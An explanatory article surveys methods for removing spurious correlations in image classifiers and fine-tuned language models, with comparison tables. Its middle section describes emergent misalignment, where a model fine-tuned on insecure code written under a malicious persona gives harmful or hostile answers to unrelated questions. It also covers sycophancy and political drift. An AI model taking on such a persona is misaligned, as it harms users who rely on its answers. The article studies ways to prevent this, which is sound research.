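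The test of Li and colleagues avoids most of the noise in this calculation because subtracting the two squared distances cancels the term ‖x‖². This leaves a position along the line between the two class centres, so the test is also a projection, onto a direction found from the class labels alone. That direction aligns with the background feature only if the background differs between the classes on average, so the test needs a strong correlation as well as a strong feature.

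### What each approach costs

A filter that balances groups needs exceptions in the data, and it wastes whatever it drops. To balance the 100 animals by dropping images, we would have to keep only five from each group, or 20 in total. The 80 discarded images all correctly showed a cow's or camel's shape. Reweighting the full set achieves the same balance with an effective sample size of 36 instead of 20. Dropping an exception by mistake does even more harm, because there are very few of them.

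Feature-level methods can keep all 100 images, but either someone has to identify the spurious feature, usually with labels, or the representation has to separate it from the core features.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same network by running each half of their method alone on Waterbirds and measuring worst-group accuracy.

| | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither half | 72.6 |
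| Balanced sampling of the guessed groups | 86.9 |
| Removal of the spurious channels | 87.9 |
| Both | 91.4 |

The two halves differ by only about one point. The full method's results had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across random seeds, and Li and colleagues ran this comparison on only one dataset. The gain from combining the halves is more convincing, and suggests that each corrects errors the other leaves. However, both halves use the same distance test to guess the groups, so the experiment compares two uses of a filter's output. It doesn't include a feature-level method that works from labels.

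Ahsan and colleagues' experiment covers the opposite case, in which ablation and balanced subsampling both had labels and neither used distances. With 25 labelled images per group, ablation beat subsampling in every setting except AlexNet on Waterbirds. When labelled images are scarce, discarding examples is usually the worse choice, but a poorly separated representation can reverse the result.

A distance filter is therefore most useful when nobody knows what the spurious feature is, the network relies on it heavily, and the dataset is large enough to contain many exceptions. It can also be the first step in a feature-level method. In CelebA, MID's third cluster revealed the role of gender, and a few hundred gender labels would then have been enough to try erasure or ablation. If the feature is already known and the exceptions are few, as with a hospital's marker on an X-ray, searching with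 a filter introduces errors and provides no new information.

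## What changes when the model is a language model being fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset. That dataset may contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, such as cows on sand, which reweighting and most filters need. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan et al., 2026) discusses a dataset of code with hidden security flaws. Its creators had told GPT-4o to write as though a malicious programmer wanted to conceal the flaws, so every example combines the task, writing vulnerable code, with a malicious persona. The equivalent with animals would be a dataset of only 45 cows on grass and 45 camels on sand.

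A few training examples that break the spurious pattern may not be enough to remove it either. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. In 99% of the 10,000 training examples, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Just Train Twice trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, but here the first model got only seven wrong. Even at five times the normal weight, these made up just 0.35% of the total. Accuracy on text without the capitalisation cue was 67.9%, slightly below the 69.6% of standard training.

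The information that distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one therefore has to come from outside the fine-tuning examples. It can come from an instruction in the prompt, what the model learned before fine-tuning, or labels collected elsewhere.

### Which of two features does the model learn?

Suppose all the code in a dataset is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. A model trained to tell them apart could be using either the language or the presence of code. Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, compared 37 text features in this way. Each comparison trained a classifier on data in which two features were perfectly correlated, then tested it on the two missing combinations, here Spanish prose and English code. The experiments covered 663 workable pairs of features, each correlated in both directions, for a total of 1,326 comparisons.

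The outcome of a contest between features A and B is D(A, B), the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A instead of B on the missing combinations. One number per feature, its strength s, predicts this well:

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

Chess ratings work the same way. The researcher left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the rest, and used them to predict the left-out pair's winner. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the activations of an unchanged model.

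There is a simple explanation for the probes. Suppose changing feature A shifts the average activation by a vector a, and changing B shifts it by b. The two training classes then differ by a + b, which is roughly the direction that the probe uses. A text with the first value of A and the second value of B lies at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint, so its score is

½(a − b)ᵀ(a + b) = ½(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²).

The probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. Fine-tuning is harder to predict from the activations, because the model learns fixed marks, such as a planted string of random characters, much more readily than their effect on the average activation would suggest.

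Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So if the sycophantic answers in a dataset also differ in style from the honest ones, a classifier will probably learn the style. Harmfulness was stronger relative to other features in a model with 27 billion parameters, but the safety-related features mostly stayed weak.

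Naming the intended feature in the prompt, for example by asking the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain, moved fine-tuning towards that feature in the large majority of cases. This mostly held when the feature would otherwise have lost to another. Naming a feature that was already very strong sometimes weakened it. Probe results barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced its activations. Naming a feature therefore seems to change which feature the model uses for its answer, but not how it represents the text.

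Counterexamples helped too, and their number mattered more than their share of the dataset. Adding one whole missing combination, labelled by the weaker feature, let the classifier get the last combination right in 69% of pairs. The classifier usually failed once the strengths differed by more than about 12.7, or odds of over 300,000 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. Most of these failures involved safety-related behaviour such as lying.

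Which feature the model learns sometimes depends on the direction of the correlation as well as the features' strength. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones learned the mood, but when the pairing was confident and sad against hesitant and happy, it learned the confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost every text the same label.

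The researcher who directed these experiments has doubts about their rigour. AI systems did most of the work, language models wrote and checked the passages, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks the overall account is about 80% likely to be right, but that at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong.

### What low-rank fine-tuning changes

Naming a feature requires someone to know what the model should learn and be able to describe it. Another approach is to look for the spurious feature in the weights by examining what fine-tuning changed.

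Each layer of a language model contains large matrices of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves such a matrix W as it is and learns a small correction. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) writes the result as

W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scale, B has only r columns and A has only r rows. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Any weight change ΔW, whether from LoRA or from training every weight, has a singular value decomposition:

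ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term scales the input's component along vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The uᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the vᵢ, and the terms are ordered from largest σᵢ to smallest. A LoRA update has at most r terms. A spurious signal is concentrated in the weight change if it occupies one or a few terms.

### GRASP: blocking the strongest direction

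Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method is called GRASP, for gradient projection of associated spurious patterns. It has three stages.

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the standard way.
2. For each matrix, keep the strongest pair of directions in the weight change, u and v, and discard everything else from this run.
3. Start again from the original model and repeat the fine-tuning. At each step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with

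g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

In coordinates where u and v are the first axes, the last stage of GRASP sets the top left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the others alone. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this blocks changes to only one of 16.8 million entries. The model can still learn to read from v and write elsewhere, or to read from elsewhere and write to u. It also keeps any use of the spurious feature that it had before fine-tuning. Linear erasure, by contrast, removes the feature from the representation whether or not the task needs it.

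In practice the block isn't perfect, because the usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradient after the projection, and LoRA updates A and B instead of W. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked 196 matrices in one model and found that the blocked direction's share of the size of the weight change fell from an average of 0.718 to 0.015.

The theory splits each example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and makes three assumptions about them.

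- **The spurious part is consistent.** Every example pushes the weights along the same pair of directions, u_S and v_S, and never the opposite way.
- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient, of total size M, is spread about evenly over R directions, so the strongest has size M/√R. Financial advice, for example, covers mortgages, pensions, taxes and much else.
- **The spurious part is surprising.** The original model doesn't expect the persona, so learning it takes a large gradient. The model can already do the task to some extent, so the task gradient is smaller.

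If α is the average size of the spurious part, the strongest directions of the weight change satisfy

|uᵀu_S| · |vᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2M/(α√R),

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 would mean that GRASP has found the spurious directions exactly. Suppose the task has 25 directions of size 1, so M is 5 and M/√R is 1. If the spurious part has size 20, the bound is 0.9. If it has size 2, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

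Blocking a direction can also remove part of the task gradient, but at most a share of order 1/√R, where R is the number of task directions, because the projection can't remove more than the size of the strongest one. That is about 20% for 25 directions and 10% for 100. These percentages refer to the gradient's size, so they don't translate directly into lost accuracy.

GRASP therefore needs a concentrated spurious signal and a task spread over many directions, whereas Sparse IRM works best with few core features. GRASP fails when the task is simple, as in the animal example. Suppose shape has strength 1, background has strength 2, and all the photographs show the usual background. Every image then has features ±(1, 2), and every gradient of a linear classifier's weights is a multiple of (1, 2). The strongest direction is a mixture of shape and background, and blocking it would stop the classifier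 from learning anything.

### How well GRASP works

Standard fine-tuning on the dataset of insecure code causes emergent misalignment, meaning that the model also gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. There is good evidence that the persona the model adopts is responsible, since the same kind of code didn't have this effect in an earlier experiment that presented it as teaching material.

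The table shows results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) is an earlier method that deletes labelled directions from the activations during training, which it finds with either principal components or a sparse autoencoder. The labelled projection blocks gradients as GRASP does but finds its direction from labelled answers. Misalignment is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the last column is the percentage of code completions that were vulnerable, as the task required.

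| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled projection, 1 pass | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled projection, 2 passes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

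GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept about 97% of the improvement from fine-tuning, measured against the original model, which wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned during the second pass, apparently because the model learned the persona along other directions. That could happen to GRASP too if the persona used more than one pair of directions, but it didn't within three passes. None of the 800 answers was misaligned, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the answers came from only eight questions. GRASP also takes more computation, with five passes through the data in total compared with two for standard fine-tuning.

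The other two tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One fine-tuned it on subtly bad medical advice. The other fine-tuned it on financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, and measured whether its answers on topics such as immigration moved to the right. The two ablation methods below delete GRASP's directions from the activations, one during training and the other when the finished model is in use. Adherence and financial content are scored from 0 to 5. Adherence measures how closely the medical answers followed the intended style of bad advice.

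| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Medical adherence | Right-leaning answers (%) | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 33.6 | 1.69 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.28 | 47.3 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3 | 2.85 | 45.9 | 0.87 |
| Ablation in use | 0.3 | 1.18 | 41.6 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 2.28 | 39.7 | 0.99 |

The medical results do not clearly show which method works best. Out of roughly 800 answers, about 22 were misaligned after standard fine-tuning, 10 with ablation during training and 4 with GRASP. The difference between 10 and 4 could be chance, and ablation during training had a higher adherence score than GRASP. Ablation while the model was in use produced the fewest misaligned answers, but the model engaged with only a third of the medical questions.

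On the financial data, GRASP cut the political drift by more than half, and the model trained with it gave more substantive advice than the model trained with standard fine-tuning. But the original model did better than all the others on both measures. Fine-tuning had made the advice worse, so this test doesn't show that GRASP preserves a useful skill.

The weight changes in both small-model tests had one dominant direction, as the theory predicts. That direction accounted for 60% of the variance in the medical test and 63% in the political one, and the remaining singular values fell gradually. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest looking for a gap after the first singular value before using GRASP, and blocking several directions if the gap comes after the second or third. A gap after the first shows that one direction dominates, but not that it is spurious. *Spectral Surgery* (2026), which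 adjusts the singular values of finished LoRA updates, found that the leading output directions were generally very similar across layers. A dominant, consistent direction may therefore be common in LoRA whatever the dataset.

### Removing the weakest directions instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, do almost the reverse of GRASP. They fine-tune all the weights, decompose each weight change and keep only the strongest k terms, without retraining afterward.

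Sun and Troitskii tested this on three models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and four datasets: CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and QQP. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and shared words are the spurious feature. They measured the gap in accuracy between groups that fit the spurious correlation and groups that don't. Truncation reduced this gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The reductions ranged from 23% to 68%, and truncation worked best when it kept only 5% to 20% of the terms. The largest reduction, 68%, is only about threefold, though they describe it as fivefold.

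Keeping the weakest terms, or a random selection, gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap, so the order of the terms matters. Training with LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256 reduced the gap only when the model also learned the task less well.

The truncation needs no labels, but choosing k does. Sun and Troitskii picked the value that reduced the gap most. They could measure the gap only because their validation data had group labels. Someone without group labels could delete terms until ordinary accuracy began to fall, but might stop at a different point.

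It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from removing the spurious feature and how much from undoing the fine-tuning in general. The singular values fall slowly, so it takes 73% to 78% of the terms to capture 90% of the squared size of the change. Keeping only 5% to 20% of the terms therefore undoes much of the fine-tuning and moves the model back towards its original, less biased state. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge they can't separate the two explanations for individual datasets.

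In one of their examples, the return to the original model explains the whole result. They put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in the training data and nowhere else. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and was 51% accurate on balanced test data, compared with 88% for the original model. As they deleted terms, accuracy rose to 87% and the gap fell. On CivilComments, by contrast, the gap fell while accuracy stayed about the same.

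### Do the two results contradict each other?

GRASP removes the strongest direction of the weight change, while Sun and Troitskii remove the weakest ones, yet both report less reliance on spurious features. The most likely explanation is that they studied different kinds of spurious features.

Suppose the earlier task with 25 directions of size 1 also has a spurious signal in a separate direction. If the signal has size 4, it comes first in the decomposition, so GRASP can find and block it, but truncation to 25 terms would keep it and delete part of the task. If the signal has size 0.5, it comes last, so truncation would delete only the spurious signal, while GRASP would block part of the task. At size 1, the decomposition cannot separate the spurious direction from the others, and neither method works reliably.

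The malicious persona probably belongs at the strong end, because it appears in every example, always pushes the same way, and isn't what the original model expects. Word overlap in MNLI and mentions of particular groups in CivilComments are different because both datasets contain exceptions that push the opposite way, as the cows on sand do. The original model may also have learned some of these associations already, which would leave less for fine-tuning to add. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover a persona the model already expects.

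The type of fine-tuning also differs. In a matrix with 1,000 singular values, keeping 5% of the terms leaves 50, while a whole LoRA update in GRASP's experiments has only 16 or 32. The terms that Sun and Troitskii delete therefore have no direct counterpart in those updates. *The Intruder Threshold* cites earlier evidence that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, gives the combined matrix new leading directions that don't resemble any in the original. So the same spurious feature might be strong in a LoRA update and weak in a full one.

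Neither paper tests its method on the other's data, which would be the clearest test. If the difference comes from the features, truncation should leave the malicious persona in place and GRASP should do little for CivilComments. If it comes from the type of fine-tuning, full fine-tuning on the insecure code should move the persona away from the strongest directions. Until someone runs these tests, we can't identify a direction as spurious from its position in the decomposition alone.

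### When the spurious feature is known

If labels for the spurious feature are available, Singh's entanglement measure offers a way to check how closely it is tied to the task. At each layer, he fits one linear probe for the label, with weights w_c, and another for the spurious feature, with weights w_s. The measure, correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE), is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

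CDRE = |w_cᵀw_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

The measure is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Singh also used it for training by adding a penalty on the correlation between the two probes' outputs in the last layer.

He tested three spurious features in two small models, with each feature matching the label in 99% of the training examples. The features were capitals, word overlap, and a prefix that named "Speaker 1" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2" before negative ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test data without the spurious correlation. The gap is how much higher the standard model's accuracy was on data where the correlation held.

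| Spurious feature | Model | Gap | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.2 | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| Capitals | Gemma 3 1B | 37.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma 3 1B | 11.5 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 15.0 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 13.0 | 81.3 | 91.3 |

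After standard training, CDRE for capitals was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma, and the penalty helped. CDRE for the speaker prefix was below 0.01, although probes could detect the prefix almost perfectly, and the penalty made no real difference. Singh concludes that a spurious feature does harm when it is aligned with the task, not merely because the representation contains it.

A low CDRE may show that this particular penalty won't help, but it doesn't show that the model is safe from the spurious feature. Llama's gap was nearly as large with the speaker prefix, where its CDRE was close to zero, as with word overlap. The figures need independent confirmation, because the gain is exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where the penalty helped, and the loss is exactly 0.2 points in the other two. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely. The penalty also had an advantage over Just Train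 Twice, because Singh fitted the probes on a separate, balanced set of examples.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a feature's effect on the output instead of its correlation with the task. In the simplest case, the penalty is the squared rate at which the output changes as the representation moves along the spurious direction. For an animal score γc + sz, where c is the shape and z the background, the penalty is s². A classifier that uses only the shape incurs no penalty, even if every cow in the training data stands on grass. A penalty on covariance with the background would rule that classifier out.

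This makes the method suitable for data in which the spurious feature always matches the label. On a version of Waterbirds where bird and background matched in every training image, Fel and colleagues report worst-group accuracy as high as the task allows. They also reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which were learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without harming the models' general abilities. The sycophancy came from the preference data as a whole, not any single example, and methods that changed only the data or the loss failed.

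The penalty depends on having the right direction, which can't be estimated from perfectly correlated data. If every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, the average difference between the grass images and the sand images reflects the animal's shape as well as the background. Penalising that direction would reduce the classifier's use of both, so the direction has to come from other images in which shape and background vary separately.

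## What happens when the methods are tested side by side?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and chose which others to compare it with. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender, of the Technical University of Berlin, published a broader comparison. They used five methods to correct the same biased image classifiers, working with small datasets in which very few images break the spurious correlation. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped develop, did best.

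The study leaves out most of the families described so far. It doesn't test reweighting for independence, correlation penalties, sparse autoencoders, representation-distance filters or limits on the number of features, so it can't show where they would rank.

### The five methods

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs a group label for every training image. It minimises the loss of the worst group,

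max_g (L_g + C/√n_g),

where L_g is the average loss in group g, n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. The second term gives priority to small groups, where a low training loss is weaker evidence of accuracy on new images. For the animals it is 0.15C for cows on grass and 0.45C for cows on sand. In practice the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. A large network can still memorise the exceptions, so the method also relies on strong weight decay and on stopping early.

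Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) is a form of erasure. Within one class, it takes the average activations of images with and without the spurious feature, and uses the difference as the feature's direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, and z is the average representation of the images without the feature, each representation x becomes

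x − vvᵀ(x − z).

After the projection, every image has the same value along v. Computing v within one class keeps the animal's shape out of v, for the same reason that Task-Conditional LEACE preserves shape. Fine-tuning then adapts the layers that follow the projection.

RR-ClArC (RR stands for "right reason") uses the same direction but doesn't project anything away. It fine-tunes the network with an extra loss,

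λ(∇f(x)ᵀv)²,

where f is the output as a function of the representation. For an animal score γc + sz, where z is now the background, this penalty is λs², as in the simplest version of Fel and colleagues' method.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training images by using a generative model to edit each photograph just enough to change the network's answer. If the network relies on the background, the edit may move a cow from grass to sand, and the network then classifies it as a camel. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges that the animal is still a cow, and the picture joins the training set with that label. If the edit has turned the cow into a camel, the method discards the picture. CFKD doesn't need group labels. In earlier work, Bender and colleagues found that it could reduce bias even when the training data contained no exceptions.

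### Eight exceptions for training, two for validation

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in a tissue sample | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

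Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except Follicles. Each version has 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings). In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class, which leaves two small groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the spurious feature and the other is split 98 to 2, so there is only one small group, of the same size. Follicles keeps its natural imbalance, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

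These conditions are severe for any method that balances groups. In the symmetric version the correlation is 0.96, so reweighting would reduce the effective sample size from 800 to 63. DFR balances the groups by dropping images, which leaves 32.

The classifiers were small image networks (ResNet-18) trained from random weights. Most of them classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. The table gives average group accuracy (the unweighted mean over the four groups), then worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. All the methods except CFKD had the true labels for the spurious feature. The last row averages the rows above.

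| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
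| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
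| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine tests. Its lead over RR-ClArC was smaller in worst-group accuracy, averaging about three points. CFKD did badly on Camelyon17. On the asymmetric version, it didn't change average group accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy by six points.

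CFKD also received more supervision than the other methods. Delzer and Bender trained a network on balanced data to serve as the teacher in place of a human expert. It judged four edited versions of every training and validation image, or 4,000 pictures for a dataset of 1,000. The other methods needed at most one label per image for the spurious feature. A human expert might need less time to provide those labels than to judge the edited images.

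DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images for the last layer, so that every method had the same data, although its developers recommend held-out images. The networks had usually fitted all 32 of these images already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, where the network got only 81.6% of the 372 balanced images right, DFR came second. The same small losses probably limited Group DRO, because the researchers applied it to the trained networks, although it normally trains a network from the start.

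DFR and Group DRO both do much better with more data. *SAGE* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 88.3% for DFR and 88.9% for Group DRO, compared with 44.6% for standard training. In the two CelebA Blond tests above, neither method exceeded 43%. The small number of exceptions in those tests probably explains the gap, though the networks may also differ.

A rough calculation, which is not from the study, shows how eight images also limit P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. Suppose a representation has 512 coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature shifts it by a vector of length L. The average of eight images has an error of length √(512/8), or 8. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

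L/√(L² + 64).

This is 0.95 for a shift of length 24 but only 0.35 for a shift of length 3, and raising the lower value to 0.9 would take about 240 images. So even if the spurious signal lies in a single direction, a handful of labels is enough to locate that direction only when the signal is strong.

### Labels found automatically

Labels for the spurious feature are rarely available, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy computes a map of how much each part contributed to the network's answer, then groups similar maps into clusters. A person inspects the clusters and decides which reflect the spurious feature.

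On Squares, nearly all these labels were right. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the small groups, but only 20% belonged there. In four of the nine cases, including both versions of CelebA Blond, the researchers couldn't get usable labels for all groups. The images in CelebA Blond often clustered by background colour instead of gender, and some in Camelyon17 clustered by a black bar across the picture. Standard clustering algorithms almost never worked, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have reproduced their results.

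In the other five cases, the automatic labels lowered average group accuracy by a mean of 3.9 points for DFR, 0.8 for Group DRO, 3.2 for P-ClArC and 3.4 for RR-ClArC. The individual changes varied widely. RR-ClArC lost 11.7 points on symmetric CelebA Smiling but gained 7.2 on symmetric Squares, where the automatic labels were almost identical to the true ones.

### Choosing a model with two images

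Such a large change from nearly identical labels suggests a problem in how the researchers chose the final model. For every method except CFKD, they kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set, where each small group has two images. Misclassifying one of these images lowers its group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5, compared with 0.26 points off the average for an image from one of the large groups in the symmetric version.

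There were at least 52 versions of P-ClArC to choose from (13 layers, two classes from which to estimate the direction, and two ways to estimate it). If each version gets half of all exceptions right, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four exceptions in the symmetric validation set right, so about three of the 52 versions would do so by luck. This is only a rough guide, because the errors of different versions are not independent.

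The study contains several examples of bad choices. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, a projection at layer 1 did best on the validation images, but layer 6 did best on the test images. On symmetric CelebA Smiling with automatic labels, the chosen version of RR-ClArC scored 57.0%, although another of the 20 top-ranked versions did about as well as the best version with true labels. The problem also occurred on Follicles, whose validation set was not among the smallest. Using the other way of estimating P-ClArC's direction there would have raised its score from 76.6% to 81.1%, a difference as large as many of those between methods.

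RR-ClArC is especially vulnerable to this problem because small changes in its settings have large effects. The researchers varied its penalty strength from 0.1 to 10 million and found that settings that worked well on one dataset could fail completely on another. CFKD avoids the problem because its stopping point for training depends on how often the teacher agrees that an edited picture has changed class. Part of its lead may therefore come from better model selection rather than from the new images.

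Methods that train without group labels often still need them to select the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. Where group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy instead, which can miss the problem entirely. In the animal example, the classifier that uses only the background has a worst-class accuracy of 90% but gets every example in its worst group wrong.

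### What standard training already learns

With enough balanced data, DFR can also measure the quality of a representation. If refitting the last layer gives high worst-group accuracy, the representation must already contain the core feature in a form a linear classifier can use. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR this way to test whether specialised training methods improve the representation or only the last layer.

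On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with Group DRO. Refitting the last layer on balanced held-out images changed these figures to 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method tested beat standard training by more than one or two points after this step. Weight decay also acted mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest afterwards.

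Much of the representation used on Waterbirds came from pre-training. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer for Waterbirds, and got 88.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. A larger network scored 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of feature learning, which weakens the case for the many methods that rely on it for evidence.

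High worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show that a method that alters the representation has improved it. The method also has to do better than refitting the last layer with the same labels, a comparison Darbinyan and colleagues didn't make for their autoencoder.

This conclusion depends on having balanced data for the refit and a network that has learned the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on a set of satellite images, even after the refit. Delzer and Bender's networks also started from random weights and were trained on only 800 images in most tests, so their representations may have contained too little of the core feature for DFR to work, no matter how many labels were used.

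Other methods have beaten last-layer retraining in some later work. For example, ablation did better on a ResNet-50 with few labels, and restricted fine-tuning did better on the biased Amazon reviews. There is also evidence that an ordinary training setting can change the representation itself.

### Large learning rates

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks in the standard way and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Larger rates made the networks less reliant on spurious features and easier to compress, up to the point where training broke down.

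The table gives the lowest and highest results over the rates they tried. Accuracy is measured on data without the spurious correlation, except for CelebA, where it is worst-group accuracy. Prunability is the share of this accuracy that remains after removing some of the network's units, averaged over nine levels of removal between 10% and 90%.

| Data and network | Accuracy (%) | Prunability |
|---|---|---|
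| Coloured digits, simple fully connected network | 72.7 to 76.1 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 68.3 to 91.5 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Faint digit beside a bright one, ResNet-50 | 42.0 to 95.7 | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| Photograph joined to a digit, ResNet-18 | 26.2 to 47.5 | 0.31 to 0.74 |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 40.9 to 48.2 | 0.34 to 0.61 |

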